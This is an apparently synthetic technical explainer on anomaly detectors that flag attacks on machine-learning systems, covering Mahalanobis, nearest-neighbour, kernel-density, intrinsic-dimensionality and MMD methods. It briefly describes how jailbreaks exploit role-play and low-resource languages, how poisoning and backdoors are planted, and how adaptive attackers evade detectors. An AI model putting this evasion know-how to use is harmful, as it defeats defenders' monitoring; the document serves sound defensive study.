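# Anomaly Detection for Catching New Attacks on Machine-Learning Systems

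## What an anomaly detector does and which attacks it looks for

An anomaly detector scores how far an item departs from normal data and flags it when the score passes a threshold. It might flag a card payment far larger than a customer's usual ones, or network traffic at an hour when the office is empty. Banks use such detectors to catch fraud, engineers use them to find failing machines, and network operators use them to find intruders. Researchers have since applied them to attacks on machine-learning systems. These systems learn from examples, and an attacker can mislead them by manipulating those examples or the inputs they receive in use, or exploit them by sending them many queries.

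Such a detector is appealing because it works from a description of normal data, which the defender usually has plenty of, and doesn't need a description of the attack.

### Signatures and models of normal behaviour

In *Micro-Signatures*, Harang and Mell divide intrusion detection, the search for break-ins on computers and networks, into signature detection and anomaly detection. A signature is a pattern that marks a known attack. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives as examples a binary string in a virus and a set of keystrokes that opens unauthorised access. A signature detector compares activity with a list of such patterns and lets everything else through. An anomaly detector models normal activity and raises an alert for anything outside the model. Signature detection can identify which attack it has found, but it misses any attack that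 nobody has catalogued. Anomaly detection can catch uncatalogued attacks, but it also raises false alarms when legitimate behaviour is unusual.

Before software detected anomalies, system administrators watched for them by hand, looking for signs such as activity on the account of a colleague who was on holiday. In 1986 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed a general model for automating this work. In her model, the system keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, compares each new log entry with the profile, updates the profile and reports deviations. By the 1990s intrusion detectors were reading logs as the computers produced them. Some methods mix anomaly detection with signature matching. Harang and Mell collected n-grams (runs of n consecutive symbols) from malicious content and from existing signatures, and used sets of these fragments to judge new traffic. They class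 their method as neither standard signature matching nor anomaly detection.

Spam filters and malware classifiers brought the problem into machine learning because they were learned systems with determined opponents. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of these attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace work on deceptive inputs for spam filters to 2004 and the first attack on training data to 2006. The 2006 attack targeted a program that automatically wrote signatures for computer worms. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to deceive neural networks with slightly altered inputs. Many researchers then tried to make networks classify the altered inputs correctly, mostly without success. Carlini and Wagner (2017) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that the field therefore turned to detecting and rejecting such inputs.

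### From reference data to a response

Most detectors for learned systems follow the same sequence of steps. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) formalizes these steps for detectors that inspect prompts to language models, and its notation also works for images, training records and other data.

The defender builds the score from reference data, R, which consists of examples of normal behaviour and, in some detectors, known attacks. One detector that Tehabsim and colleagues study uses 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious, so it falls between the two traditions of intrusion detection.

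The designer next chooses the features, the numbers that represent each item. They may be raw, like the brightness of each pixel, or derived, like word counts. Many recent detectors work in feature space, the space of numerical vectors that a network's inner layers compute from its inputs. The detector uses these features to compute a score, s(x; R), which measures how far a new item x departs from the reference data R. By convention, a higher score means a more unusual item.

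A score is not yet a decision. To set the threshold, the defender takes calibration data, C: normal examples kept apart from the reference data. The separation matters because a detector may score the very examples it learned from as more normal than fresh ones, which would put the threshold too low. The defender then chooses a false-alarm budget, α, and sets the threshold τ at the point that a share α of the calibration scores exceed:

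τ = Q₁₋α({s(x; R) : x ∈ C})

Here Q₁₋α is the (1 − α) quantile. With a budget of 1 percent and 1,000 calibration prompts, about ten of those prompts score above τ. The detector flags a new item when s(x; R) > τ. Replacing C changes only the threshold, whereas replacing R can change both the threshold and the scores.

Depending on the application, the system can reject a flagged item, log it for later study, or send it to a person. In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, a review of defences, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) regard rejection as essential for authentication, since a system that controls entry to a building doesn't need to guess the identity of someone it can't recognise. Human review suits cases where a wrong rejection would be harmful. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that harvest passwords), which passed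 the pages it was unsure about to security analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive the system. The alterations were crude, mostly cropping, masking and blurring, and did not use the mathematical methods common in the research literature.

### Where the attacks strike

Some attacks target a trained model while it is in use. One kind uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that the model gets them wrong. Carlini and Wagner define an adversarial example as an input x′ that is close to a natural input x but for which C(x′) differs from C(x), where C(x) is the class the model assigns to x. The example is targeted if the attacker chose the wrong class in advance. Closeness can be measured by the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean distance between the two images, or the largest change in any single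 pixel. Attacks can also use physical objects, as when researchers made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them.

Language models face a different attack during use, the jailbreak, which is a prompt written to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues describe two weaknesses that hand-written jailbreaks exploit. The first is that a model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its training to refuse, and some prompts exploit this by, for instance, assigning the model a role. The second is that safety training does not cover every form of request the model understands, so other prompts use a form it missed, such as a translation into a less common language.

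Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the data or updates from which a model learns. In 2016, for example, Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and let it learn from conversations as they happened. Users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft withdrew it. Attackers can also tamper with updates in federated learning, where many devices train one shared model and send their changes to a central server. A compromised device can send a harmful change without tampering with any data set.

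A backdoor is behaviour an attacker hides in a model so that it appears only when a trigger is present. In 2017, Gu and colleagues introduced BadNets, the first such attack on image classifiers. They added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choosing. The trained network then assigned that class to any image with the patch. A backdoored model is meant to behave normally on clean images, since a visible loss of accuracy would give the attack away, so ordinary testing reveals little.

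In model copying, or model extraction, an attacker queries a model that a company offers online and uses the answers to reconstruct the model or train an imitation. The attacker does not need to alter inputs or have access to training. The first demonstrations copied decision trees and small neural networks from commercial prediction services. Miller and colleagues mention that an attacker may want to avoid paying for the service or, more worryingly, to find the model's weaknesses by testing adversarial examples on the copy. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists anomaly detection among the defences, along with methods such as watermarking, which leaves a mark that helps the owner identify a copy.

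The data a detector must examine depends on where the attack occurs. It can score inputs one at a time to find adversarial examples and jailbreaks, but to find poisoning it must search a whole training set or a round of updates. In a copying attack, each query may look like an ordinary customer's, so that only the series is unusual. Statisticians call such a series a collective anomaly, and a single unusual item a point anomaly.

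### True positives, false positives and AUROC

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs it flags. Suppose a detector gives ten normal inputs the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 14, and five attacks the scores 9, 11, 12, 13 and 15. It flags every input that scores above the threshold.

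| Threshold | Attacks flagged | True-positive rate | Normal inputs flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 10 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 14 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

Researchers often want one figure that does not depend on the threshold, and most use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random normal input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The example has 50 pairs of one attack and one normal input. The attack with score 9 outranks eight normal inputs, the attacks with scores 11, 12 and 13 outrank nine each, and the attack with score 15 outranks all ten. The attack therefore scores higher in 45 of the 50 pairs, which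 gives an AUROC of 0.90.

The detector may perform worse in service than this figure suggests. An operator who can tolerate no false alarms must set the threshold at 14, where the detector misses four in five attacks. When normal inputs vastly outnumber attacks, as they usually do, the table's results for strict thresholds are the ones that matter.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses several problems to test a detector that looks for unusual processing inside a model. Its main experiments concern backdoors, but with the same settings the detector also reached an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.98 against adversarial examples from four well-known attack methods on a standard image classifier. This gives some hope that one model of normal behaviour can work against several kinds of attack, though an AUROC of 0.88 doesn't show how many attacks the detector would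 catch at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

### What the attacker knows

A detection rate means little unless we know whether the attacker was trying to avoid detection. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three kinds of attacker. An oblivious attacker does not know there is a detector and tries to fool only the underlying model. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the detection method and how the defender trained the detector, but does not have the trained detector's parameters or the exact training data. An attacker with full knowledge also has the parameters, and can search for an input that both deceives the model and passes the detector. An adaptive attacker has limited or full knowledge of the detector and designs the attack to pass it.

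The cases are ordered by difficulty for the defender, so not all of them always need testing. A detector that fails against oblivious attackers will fail against the others. If an attack with full knowledge fails, the same attack with less knowledge will also fail. The middle case needs testing only if the detector stops oblivious attackers but not fully informed ones. To simulate it, Carlini and Wagner train a substitute detector in the same way on separate data, attack the substitute, and check whether the resulting inputs also get past the original.

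Security researchers also classify attacks as white-box, grey-box or black-box, depending on whether the attacker has full, partial or minimal knowledge of the system. These terms can mislead here because an attacker may know the model without knowing the detector. Miller and colleagues accept that an attacker may know everything about a classifier, since secrecy is a poor basis for security, but they find it less plausible that the attacker also knows everything about a detector used alongside it. Vassilev and colleagues defend the full-knowledge assumption because it tests a system against the worst case, however rare. The disagreement matters because many detectors that stop oblivious attackers fail against adaptive ones.

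### Unusual and hostile

Every method of anomaly detection relies on the assumption that attacks look unusual in some measurable way. Miller and colleagues state this assumption for detectors built without attack examples, which depend on altered inputs having "detectable atypicality relative to clean patterns".

There are reasons to expect an attack to leave a detectable trace. An attacker has to change something, and Miller and colleagues point out that a stronger attack, with larger alterations or a larger share of poisoned data, may also be easier to detect. Some jailbreaks work because they lie outside the range of the safety training. But a trace is not guaranteed. Carlini and Wagner concluded that properties earlier researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. For backdoors, Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that, without some further assumption about the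 attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. If a patch always accompanies one label, for example, the learning algorithm treats it like any other useful feature.

Even where the assumption holds, a high score measures how unusual an input is, not the intent behind it. For example, when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, its images may differ in contrast from those used to train the diagnostic model. They are then out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the data the system was built on. A detector may flag every one of them even though no one has attacked anything. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports a similar result in a laboratory test, using a language model trained to judge sums as true or false differently depending on whether the prompt named Alice or Bob. With only Alice examples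 as reference data, the detector separated the Bob examples perfectly (an AUROC of 1.0). It detected a real difference in how the model worked, which would have been there even if Bob had been a legitimate user.

A detector can also miss a hostile item because it looks ordinary. Miller and colleagues note that poisoned training data can consist of entirely typical examples with wrong labels. A detector that scores only photographs will pass a clear photograph of a truck labeled "car". A detector that also uses the label might catch it by comparing the photograph with others labeled "car".

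## Measuring the distance from an input to normal data

Many detectors score an input by its distance from the reference data. The designer has to choose which kind of distance to use and whether to measure it on the raw input or on something computed from it.

### Why detectors work in feature space

Distance computed directly from pixel values is a poor guide to whether an image is an attack. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes most of its pixel values but not what it shows, so the shifted photograph can be far from the original. An adversarial example is, by definition, very close to a natural image. A threshold loose enough to accept the shifted photograph will therefore accept the adversarial example too.

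Carlini and Wagner's experiments on detectors that worked directly on pixels support this. On MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, these detectors gave reasonable protection against weak attacks but failed against strong ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images of ten kinds of object, even weak attacks often got through. Raw text has a similar problem. "Give me a refund" and "I want my money back" share no words, while "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" differ by only one word.

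A trained network's inner layers give a more useful measure. To classify images, the network must group images of the same class and separate different classes. If changing a few pixel values alters the network's answer, the change must therefore cause a large movement somewhere in feature space. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) add in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* that deeper layers arrange the data in simpler shapes than the input space does, which makes normal regions easier to describe.

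Most distance detectors take the feature vector z = f(x) that a chosen layer before the output computes from the input x, and compare it with the vectors of the reference examples. They don't use the network's output probabilities because a network can be highly confident about an input that resembles nothing in its training data.

### The Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary (Euclidean) distance treats all directions alike. Features don't vary equally, though, and a small departure in a feature that hardly ever changes may be stranger than a large one in a feature that changes all the time. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

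d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the reference vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together.

Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. Their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, and the formula divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The point (3, 0) scores 3/2 = 1.5, and the point (0, 1.5) scores 1.5/0.5 = 3. The second point is twice as unusual, although the first is twice as far from the mean in ordinary distance.

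Correlation also affects the distance. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but the first scores about 1.05 and the second about 3.16, because the second has one feature high and the other low. A detector that checked each feature separately would rate the two points as equally unusual.

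### The detector of Lee and colleagues

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) made the best-known use of this distance against attacks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Their detector works with an already trained image classifier and does not change it.

First, the detector runs the training images through the network and computes a mean feature vector μ_c for each class c. It then computes one covariance matrix for all classes together, by measuring how far each image's vector lies from the mean of its own class:

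Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i in class c} (f(x_i) − μ_c)(f(x_i) − μ_c)ᵀ

N is the number of training images. This amounts to modelling each class as a Gaussian cloud, where the clouds have different centres but the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify the model on the grounds that a classifier built from such clouds has the same mathematical form as the last layer of a standard neural network. When they classified images by the nearest cloud, the accuracy roughly matched the network's.

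For a new input, the detector measures the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

M(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The minimum is there because a normal picture of a cat needs to resemble other cats, not the average of cats, trucks and ships.

The detector also repeats the measurement at several layers and takes a weighted sum of the results, since some anomalies show more clearly in early layers than in the last one. It also changes each pixel slightly in whichever direction reduces the distance, and then measures again. In the experiments, this pixel change separated normal and abnormal inputs more clearly, even though it reduces the distance for both.

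Lee and colleagues measured how much each part contributed, using a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar inputs were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN data set. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the network's own confidence flagged 32.5 percent of the house numbers, and the plain distance at the last layer flagged 54.5 percent. Combining layers alone raised this to 91.5 percent, preprocessing alone to 92.3 percent, and both together to 96.4 percent. The refinements contributed more than the change from confidence to distance.

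To test it on attacks, they compared the detector with two earlier scores. Kernel density measures how crowded the reference data are around an input, and local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the input. The four attacks, all oblivious to the detector, were FGSM, which alters all pixels in a single step; BIM, which repeats that step in smaller amounts; DeepFool, which looks for a short path across a class boundary; and C&W, a stronger method from Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The table gives the AUROC for the ResNet on CIFAR-10.

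| Score | Attack used to fit the detector | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with network confidence | Same as tested | 0.812 | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.559 |
| Kernel density with network confidence | FGSM only | 0.835 | 0.162 | 0.768 | 0.563 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Same as tested | 0.997 | 0.963 | 0.885 | 0.822 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | FGSM only | 0.997 | 0.954 | 0.719 | 0.775 |
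| Mahalanobis | Same as tested | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| Mahalanobis | FGSM only | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.781 | 0.939 |

The class means and covariance come from normal images alone, but a small classifier learns the layer weights from both normal and attacked images. The "same as tested" rows in the second column therefore measure detection of known attacks. The "FGSM only" rows come closer to testing a new attack. In those rows, the Mahalanobis detector did almost as well against BIM and C&W, but its AUROC against DeepFool fell from 0.916 to 0.781. BIM is a mild test because it applies FGSM repeatedly.

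The choice of tuning examples had a larger effect on unfamiliar images. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a related set with a hundred classes, the detector flagged 91.9 percent of the house numbers when Lee and colleagues tuned it on other house numbers, but 41.9 percent when they tuned it on FGSM images.

### Estimating the covariance from too few examples

The formula requires the inverse of Σ, which may not exist. A covariance matrix estimated from n examples shows variation in at most n − 1 directions. If there are more features than that, the remaining directions appear to have no variance, and computing the distance would require dividing by zero. For example, CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, while the last layer of the ResNet produces 512 numbers, so no class has enough images for an invertible matrix of its own. A single matrix for all classes avoids this problem because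 it is estimated from all 50,000 training images.

Even when the inverse exists, a small sample makes the smallest variances look smaller than they are, and dividing by them exaggerates distances. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ_γ = (1 − γ) Σ̂ + γ v I

Σ̂ is the original estimate, v is the average variance of the features, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the estimated variance is 4 in one direction and 0 in the other, so v = 2. With γ = 0.1, the variances become 3.8 and 0.2. The score of a point one unit from the mean in the second direction, previously undefined, is now √(1/0.2), or about 2.2. A larger γ makes the score more stable but discards more of the estimated shape of the data. At γ = 1, the ranking is the same as with ordinary distance.

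*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the matrix invertible in other ways. It first compresses the features into fewer dimensions with a random projection, and it keeps the smallest variance from falling below a set minimum. To handle reference data that contain some bad examples, its estimator looks for the subset of examples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant (roughly, the most compact subset) and ignores the rest. If it keeps 75 of every 100 examples in each class, bad examples can push the estimate arbitrarily far only if they make up at least 26 of every 100 in some class.

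Poor estimation can also make a detector look better than it is. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) gave each class its own covariance matrix and set the detection threshold on the same images he had used to fit the detector. The detector seemed to withstand attack, but it caught attacks because it flagged most inputs, including 77 percent of new normal images instead of the intended 5 percent.

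### Why the distance works

The central assumption of Lee and colleagues' model, that all classes share one covariance matrix, is probably false. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, point out that a standard classifier distinguishes classes largely by the angle of the feature vector. Each class therefore spreads outwards from the origin in its own direction, so their covariances differ. The two researchers asked why the detector performs so well anyway.

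Their analysis rewrites the squared distance as a sum over the principal components, which are the uncorrelated directions in which the data vary, ordered from most variance to least:

d² = Σ_i y_i² / λ_i

Here y_i is the input's displacement along component i, and λ_i is the variance of the normal data along that component. Since λ_i is in the denominator, a small displacement along a low-variance component can add a lot to the total, as it did for the point (0, 1.5).

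Kamoi and Kobayashi then split the 512 components of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 into two groups. The first nine accounted for about 70 percent of the variance and held nearly all the information needed for classification. A classifier using only those nine reached 94.1 percent accuracy, the same as with all 512, while one using only the other 503 reached 20.5 percent. The other 503 were more useful for detecting house numbers. The distance over them had an AUROC of 0.941, slightly above the 0.939 of the full distance, while the distance over the first nine had an AUROC of 0.881, below the 0.893 of plain Euclidean distance.

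So the detector relies mainly on directions that the classifier hardly uses. Normal images barely vary along these directions, while unfamiliar and adversarial images vary more. This may explain the results against oblivious attackers. An attack aimed only at the classifier's answer isn't designed to keep the feature vector normal in directions that don't affect that answer.

They also dropped the classes and measured the distance to one overall mean with one overall covariance. On CIFAR-10, this simpler score did about as well as the original against all four attacks when fitted on the attack being tested. But on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet, its AUROC against DeepFool was 0.735, compared with 0.853 for the version with class means.

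### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A Gaussian cloud is a poor description of normal data that form a ring, a curve or several separate clumps. At the centre of a ring, for example, there may be no data at all, yet the Mahalanobis score there is zero. Nearest-neighbour methods avoid the problem because they assume no shape. The simplest score is the distance to the k-th closest reference vector:

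s(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x₍ₖ₎)‖

With k = 1, a single odd example in the reference data would make everything near it look normal. With a larger k, an input looks normal only if several reference examples are close by. The method catches inputs in any empty region, including gaps between clusters. Its drawbacks are that the defender must store and search the reference vectors and use the same threshold for dense and sparse regions.

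The second cost is the reason for the local outlier factor, which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues proposed in 2000. It compares the density around a point with the density around the point's neighbours. Let d_k(B) be the distance from B to its own k-th nearest neighbour, and N_k(A) the k nearest neighbours of A. Then:

reach(A, B) = max(d_k(B), d(A, B))

density(A) = 1 / (average of reach(A, B) over B in N_k(A))

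LOF(A) = (average of density(B) over B in N_k(A)) / density(A)

The maximum in the first line smooths out random differences between points that are very close together. A factor near 1 means that A's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours', and a factor well above 1 marks an outlier.

Typical neighbour distances might be 0.1 in a dense clump and 2 in a sparse one. A new point 1 unit away from the dense clump has a density of about 1, against about 10 for its neighbours, so its factor is about 10. A typical member of the sparse clump has a factor of about 1. Plain nearest-neighbour distance would instead rank the sparse clump's member as more anomalous, since 2 is more than 1.

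The local outlier factor is hard to interpret in absolute terms. A value of 1.1 may mark an outlier in one data set, while 2 is ordinary in another with strong local variation. A defender can use calibration data to set a threshold for the whole data set, but this does not correct for differences between its regions. Exact duplicates can make a density infinite, and the geometric intuition behind the method applies only in low-dimensional spaces. If a defender searches a collection that already contains attacks, and more than k of them lie close together, each looks normal because its nearest neighbours are also attacks.

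### Kernel density

Kernel density estimation gives every reference example some influence and lets the influence fade with distance. Feinman and colleagues applied it to the last hidden layer of a network. If the network assigns x to class t, and X_t is the set of training examples of that class, the density is

K(x) = (1/|X_t|) Σ_{x_i in X_t} exp(−‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖² / σ²)

The detector flags an input whose estimated density is low. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly each training example's influence fades with distance. If σ is too small, the estimate has a spike at each training example and gaps in between, so normal inputs fall into the gaps and are flagged. If σ is too large, the spikes merge into one smooth hill, and the detector can't distinguish normal inputs from nearby abnormal ones. With more training data, the bandwidth can be smaller.

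The idea is that an adversarial example moves away from its true class without fully reaching the false one. When Feinman and colleagues ran a BIM attack on MNIST, the density under the true class fell and the density under the false class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step at which the network changed its answer. They expected the density score to work when the altered image ended up far from the false class's training examples, and to fail when it came very near them, either in a pocket inside the false class's region or close to the boundary between the two classes. For such cases they added a second measurement, the variation in the network's answers when parts of it are randomly switched off. With both measurements, the AUROC on MNIST was 0.926.

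Later tests showed that the failures were common. Carlini and Wagner ran their attack without trying to evade the detector. Kernel density detected the resulting images on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where 80 percent of the adversarial images had a higher density than the natural images they came from. Because higher density counts as more normal, no threshold could make the detector work on CIFAR-10.

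One likely reason is that the score compares an image only with the class the network assigns to it. A natural photograph may be atypical of its class, while an attack can move an image well inside the region of the false class. Lee and colleagues' comparison fits this result. Their version of the score had an AUROC of only 0.559 against the C&W attack on CIFAR-10, and their figure of 0.162 for BIM, far below chance, shows the reversed ranking more clearly. On MNIST, where the detector stopped the oblivious attack, an informed attacker could still evade it by altering the images more.

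### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Nearest-neighbour distance and kernel density both depend on how close the neighbours are. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) instead examines how the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles its number of neighbours. On a flat surface the number quadruples, and in a solid it grows eightfold. The rate of growth therefore indicates how many dimensions the data fill near that point.

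If F(r) is the probability that a random example lies within distance r of x, the local intrinsic dimensionality is the limit of r F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero. In practice a detector estimates it from the distances r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = −( (1/k) Σ_i ln(r_i / r_k) )⁻¹

With neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimated dimension is about 1.7. With neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is about 8.5, although the farthest neighbour is at the same distance. Having most neighbours near the outer edge is a sign of high dimension, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface.

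Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have high estimated dimensionality. They argue that natural images lie close to surfaces with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. An attack may alter every pixel, which pushes the image off its surface into a region where its neighbours come from several different surfaces. They give an example in which an adversarial point and a normal point can't be distinguished by number of neighbours (50 for both), mean neighbour distance (0.19) or kernel density (0.92). The estimated dimensionality, however, is 4.36 for the adversarial point and 1.53 for the normal one.

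To build a detector, they compute the estimate at each layer and train a classifier on the results for normal, randomly noisy and adversarial images. The noisy images train the classifier not to treat harmless noise as an attack. Estimates from 20 neighbours within a random batch of 100 images were enough to separate adversarial images from the rest. The method has the same drawback as Lee and colleagues' layer weights, since the defender has to supply examples of some attack.

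The method's performance depends on how the attacker makes the images. An attack can stop as soon as the network's answer changes, or continue until the network is very confident in the wrong answer. Ma and colleagues left that variation to future work. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* and found that detection got worse when attacks differed in confidence. They also tested presenting images made to deceive one network to another, which often deceives the second network too, and found local intrinsic dimensionality ineffective against these images. Neither variation requires the attacker to know that a detector is in place.

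### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Lee and colleagues' detector is still a standard point of comparison. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) includes it among six baseline defences. Researchers now also apply the same distance to language-model prompts and to a model's internal processing on trusted examples. Recent comparisons clarify when the distance is reliable.

The largest of them, *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), tested 44 networks on unfamiliar images rather than attacks. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The Mahalanobis score's performance differed widely between networks of similar quality. On one set of unfamiliar images, with the false-positive rate at 5 percent, the score missed 58.2 percent of the images with one network and 31.3 percent with another, although the first network was the better classifier.

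They traced much of the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If each class followed a Gaussian distribution, the lengths within a class would be nearly equal. In the networks where detection was poor, the lengths varied widely, and longer vectors received higher scores whether or not the image was unfamiliar. The detector missed unfamiliar images with short vectors, including some that should have been easy to catch, such as plain black or single-coloured pictures. The remedy is to divide each feature vector by its own length before computing anything else. The table shows the average share of unfamiliar images missed over the 44 networks and five test sets, again at a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

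| Score | Unfamiliar images missed |
|---|---|
| Network's top probability | 52.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Mahalanobis with equal-length vectors | 34.9% |

Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data from the distance to the nearest class. Scaling the feature vectors to equal length improved the ordinary Mahalanobis score for 41 of the 44 networks. Even so, the best method in the table missed more than a third of the unfamiliar images on average.

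Borji tested detection of attacks using a ResNet on CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the Mahalanobis score flagged 98 percent of adversarial images from PGD, a standard attack that alters an image in repeated small steps. The network's top probability flagged none of them. The Mahalanobis score flagged only 70 percent of house-number images, so a detector can be better at catching attacks than at catching harmless but unfamiliar pictures.

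His main subject was a different kind of altered image, changed so much that people can no longer tell what it shows, although the network still gives its original, correct answer with almost complete confidence. Five people in a pilot study recognised only 8 percent of the most heavily altered images. The Mahalanobis score flagged all of these images. The network's top probability flagged none, and neither did a nearest-neighbour detector that compared only the angles between feature vectors. Müller and Hein's remedy of dividing by length also keeps only the angle, so it might weaken detection of some attacks, which their tests on unfamiliar images could not reveal.

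The result also depended on the network. When Borji replaced the ResNet with a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the Mahalanobis score caught only 43 to 50 percent of the heavily altered images. With the ResNet, an attacker who knew about the detector could cut its detection rate on these images from 100 percent to zero.

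## Statistical tests on batches and single inputs

A statistical test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed when nothing is wrong. For a single input, this can show how often a normal input would lie at least as far from the reference data, which a distance score alone does not. Tests can also examine a batch of inputs together, which may reveal a change too small to notice in any one of them.

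### Maximum mean discrepancy

Suppose a defender has a reference set of clean images and a batch of recent queries, and wants to know whether both come from the same source. Comparing the two averages is not enough, because two sources can have the same average and differ in spread or shape. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, compare the averages of many functions of the data and keep the largest difference, which they call the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

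MMD(P, Q) = sup_{f in F} ( E[f(x)] − E[f(y)] )

Here x comes from source P, y comes from source Q, F is the set of functions allowed, and "sup" means the largest value that any of them can reach. F needs enough functions to detect real differences, but if it contains every continuous function, some function will separate any two finite samples, even samples from the same source.

Gretton and colleagues use smooth functions built from a kernel k(x, y), which measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With a kernel, there is no need to search through the functions, because the largest difference has an exact formula:

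MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here, x′ and y′ are second, independent draws from the same sources as x and y. The formula adds the average similarity within each source and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only if the two sources are identical. A quadratic kernel also gives zero for different sources that share a mean and a variance.

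For the sets {0, 1} and {3, 4} with σ = 1, the similarity within each set is 0.607, and the average similarity between the sets is 0.039. The estimate of MMD² is therefore 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.039, or about 1.13.

### The permutation test

The figure 1.13 means little until we know what values to expect from two sets with the same source. The permutation test finds out by shuffling the data. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, set it out as follows:

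1. Compute the statistic T for the real reference set and the real batch.
2. Pool all the inputs, shuffle them, and split them into two sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute the statistic for the shuffled sets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are R shuffled values.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffled values that are at least T) / (R + 1), and flag the batch if p is no larger than the false-alarm budget α.

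If both sets have the same source, the labels "reference" and "query" are arbitrary, and the real split is just one more random split, so it will rank among the most extreme 5 percent of splits at most 5 percent of the time. With 199 shuffles, of which three give a value of at least T, p is (3 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 0.02. The 5 percent limit on false alarms holds for any number of shuffles, but a test with too few can't flag anything. With ten shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, which is above the 0.05 threshold.

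Small batches cause a similar problem. There are only three ways to divide the numbers 0, 1, 3 and 4 into two pairs, and the MMD² estimates for them are 1.13, −0.48 and −0.65. (An estimate can be negative even though the true value can't.) The real split has the highest value, but a random split would have it one time in three, no matter how many times we shuffle.

### Why the test failed in 2017

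Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a Gaussian kernel to raw inputs. They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size if the test flagged all 200 batches they tried. On MNIST, batches of 50 images were enough to detect the one-step FGSM attack, while an attack that alters only a few pixels required 100. An attack on decision trees that altered about one pixel per image was not confidently detected even with 500. The test accepted about 95 percent of clean batches, as expected with a false-alarm rate set at 5 percent.

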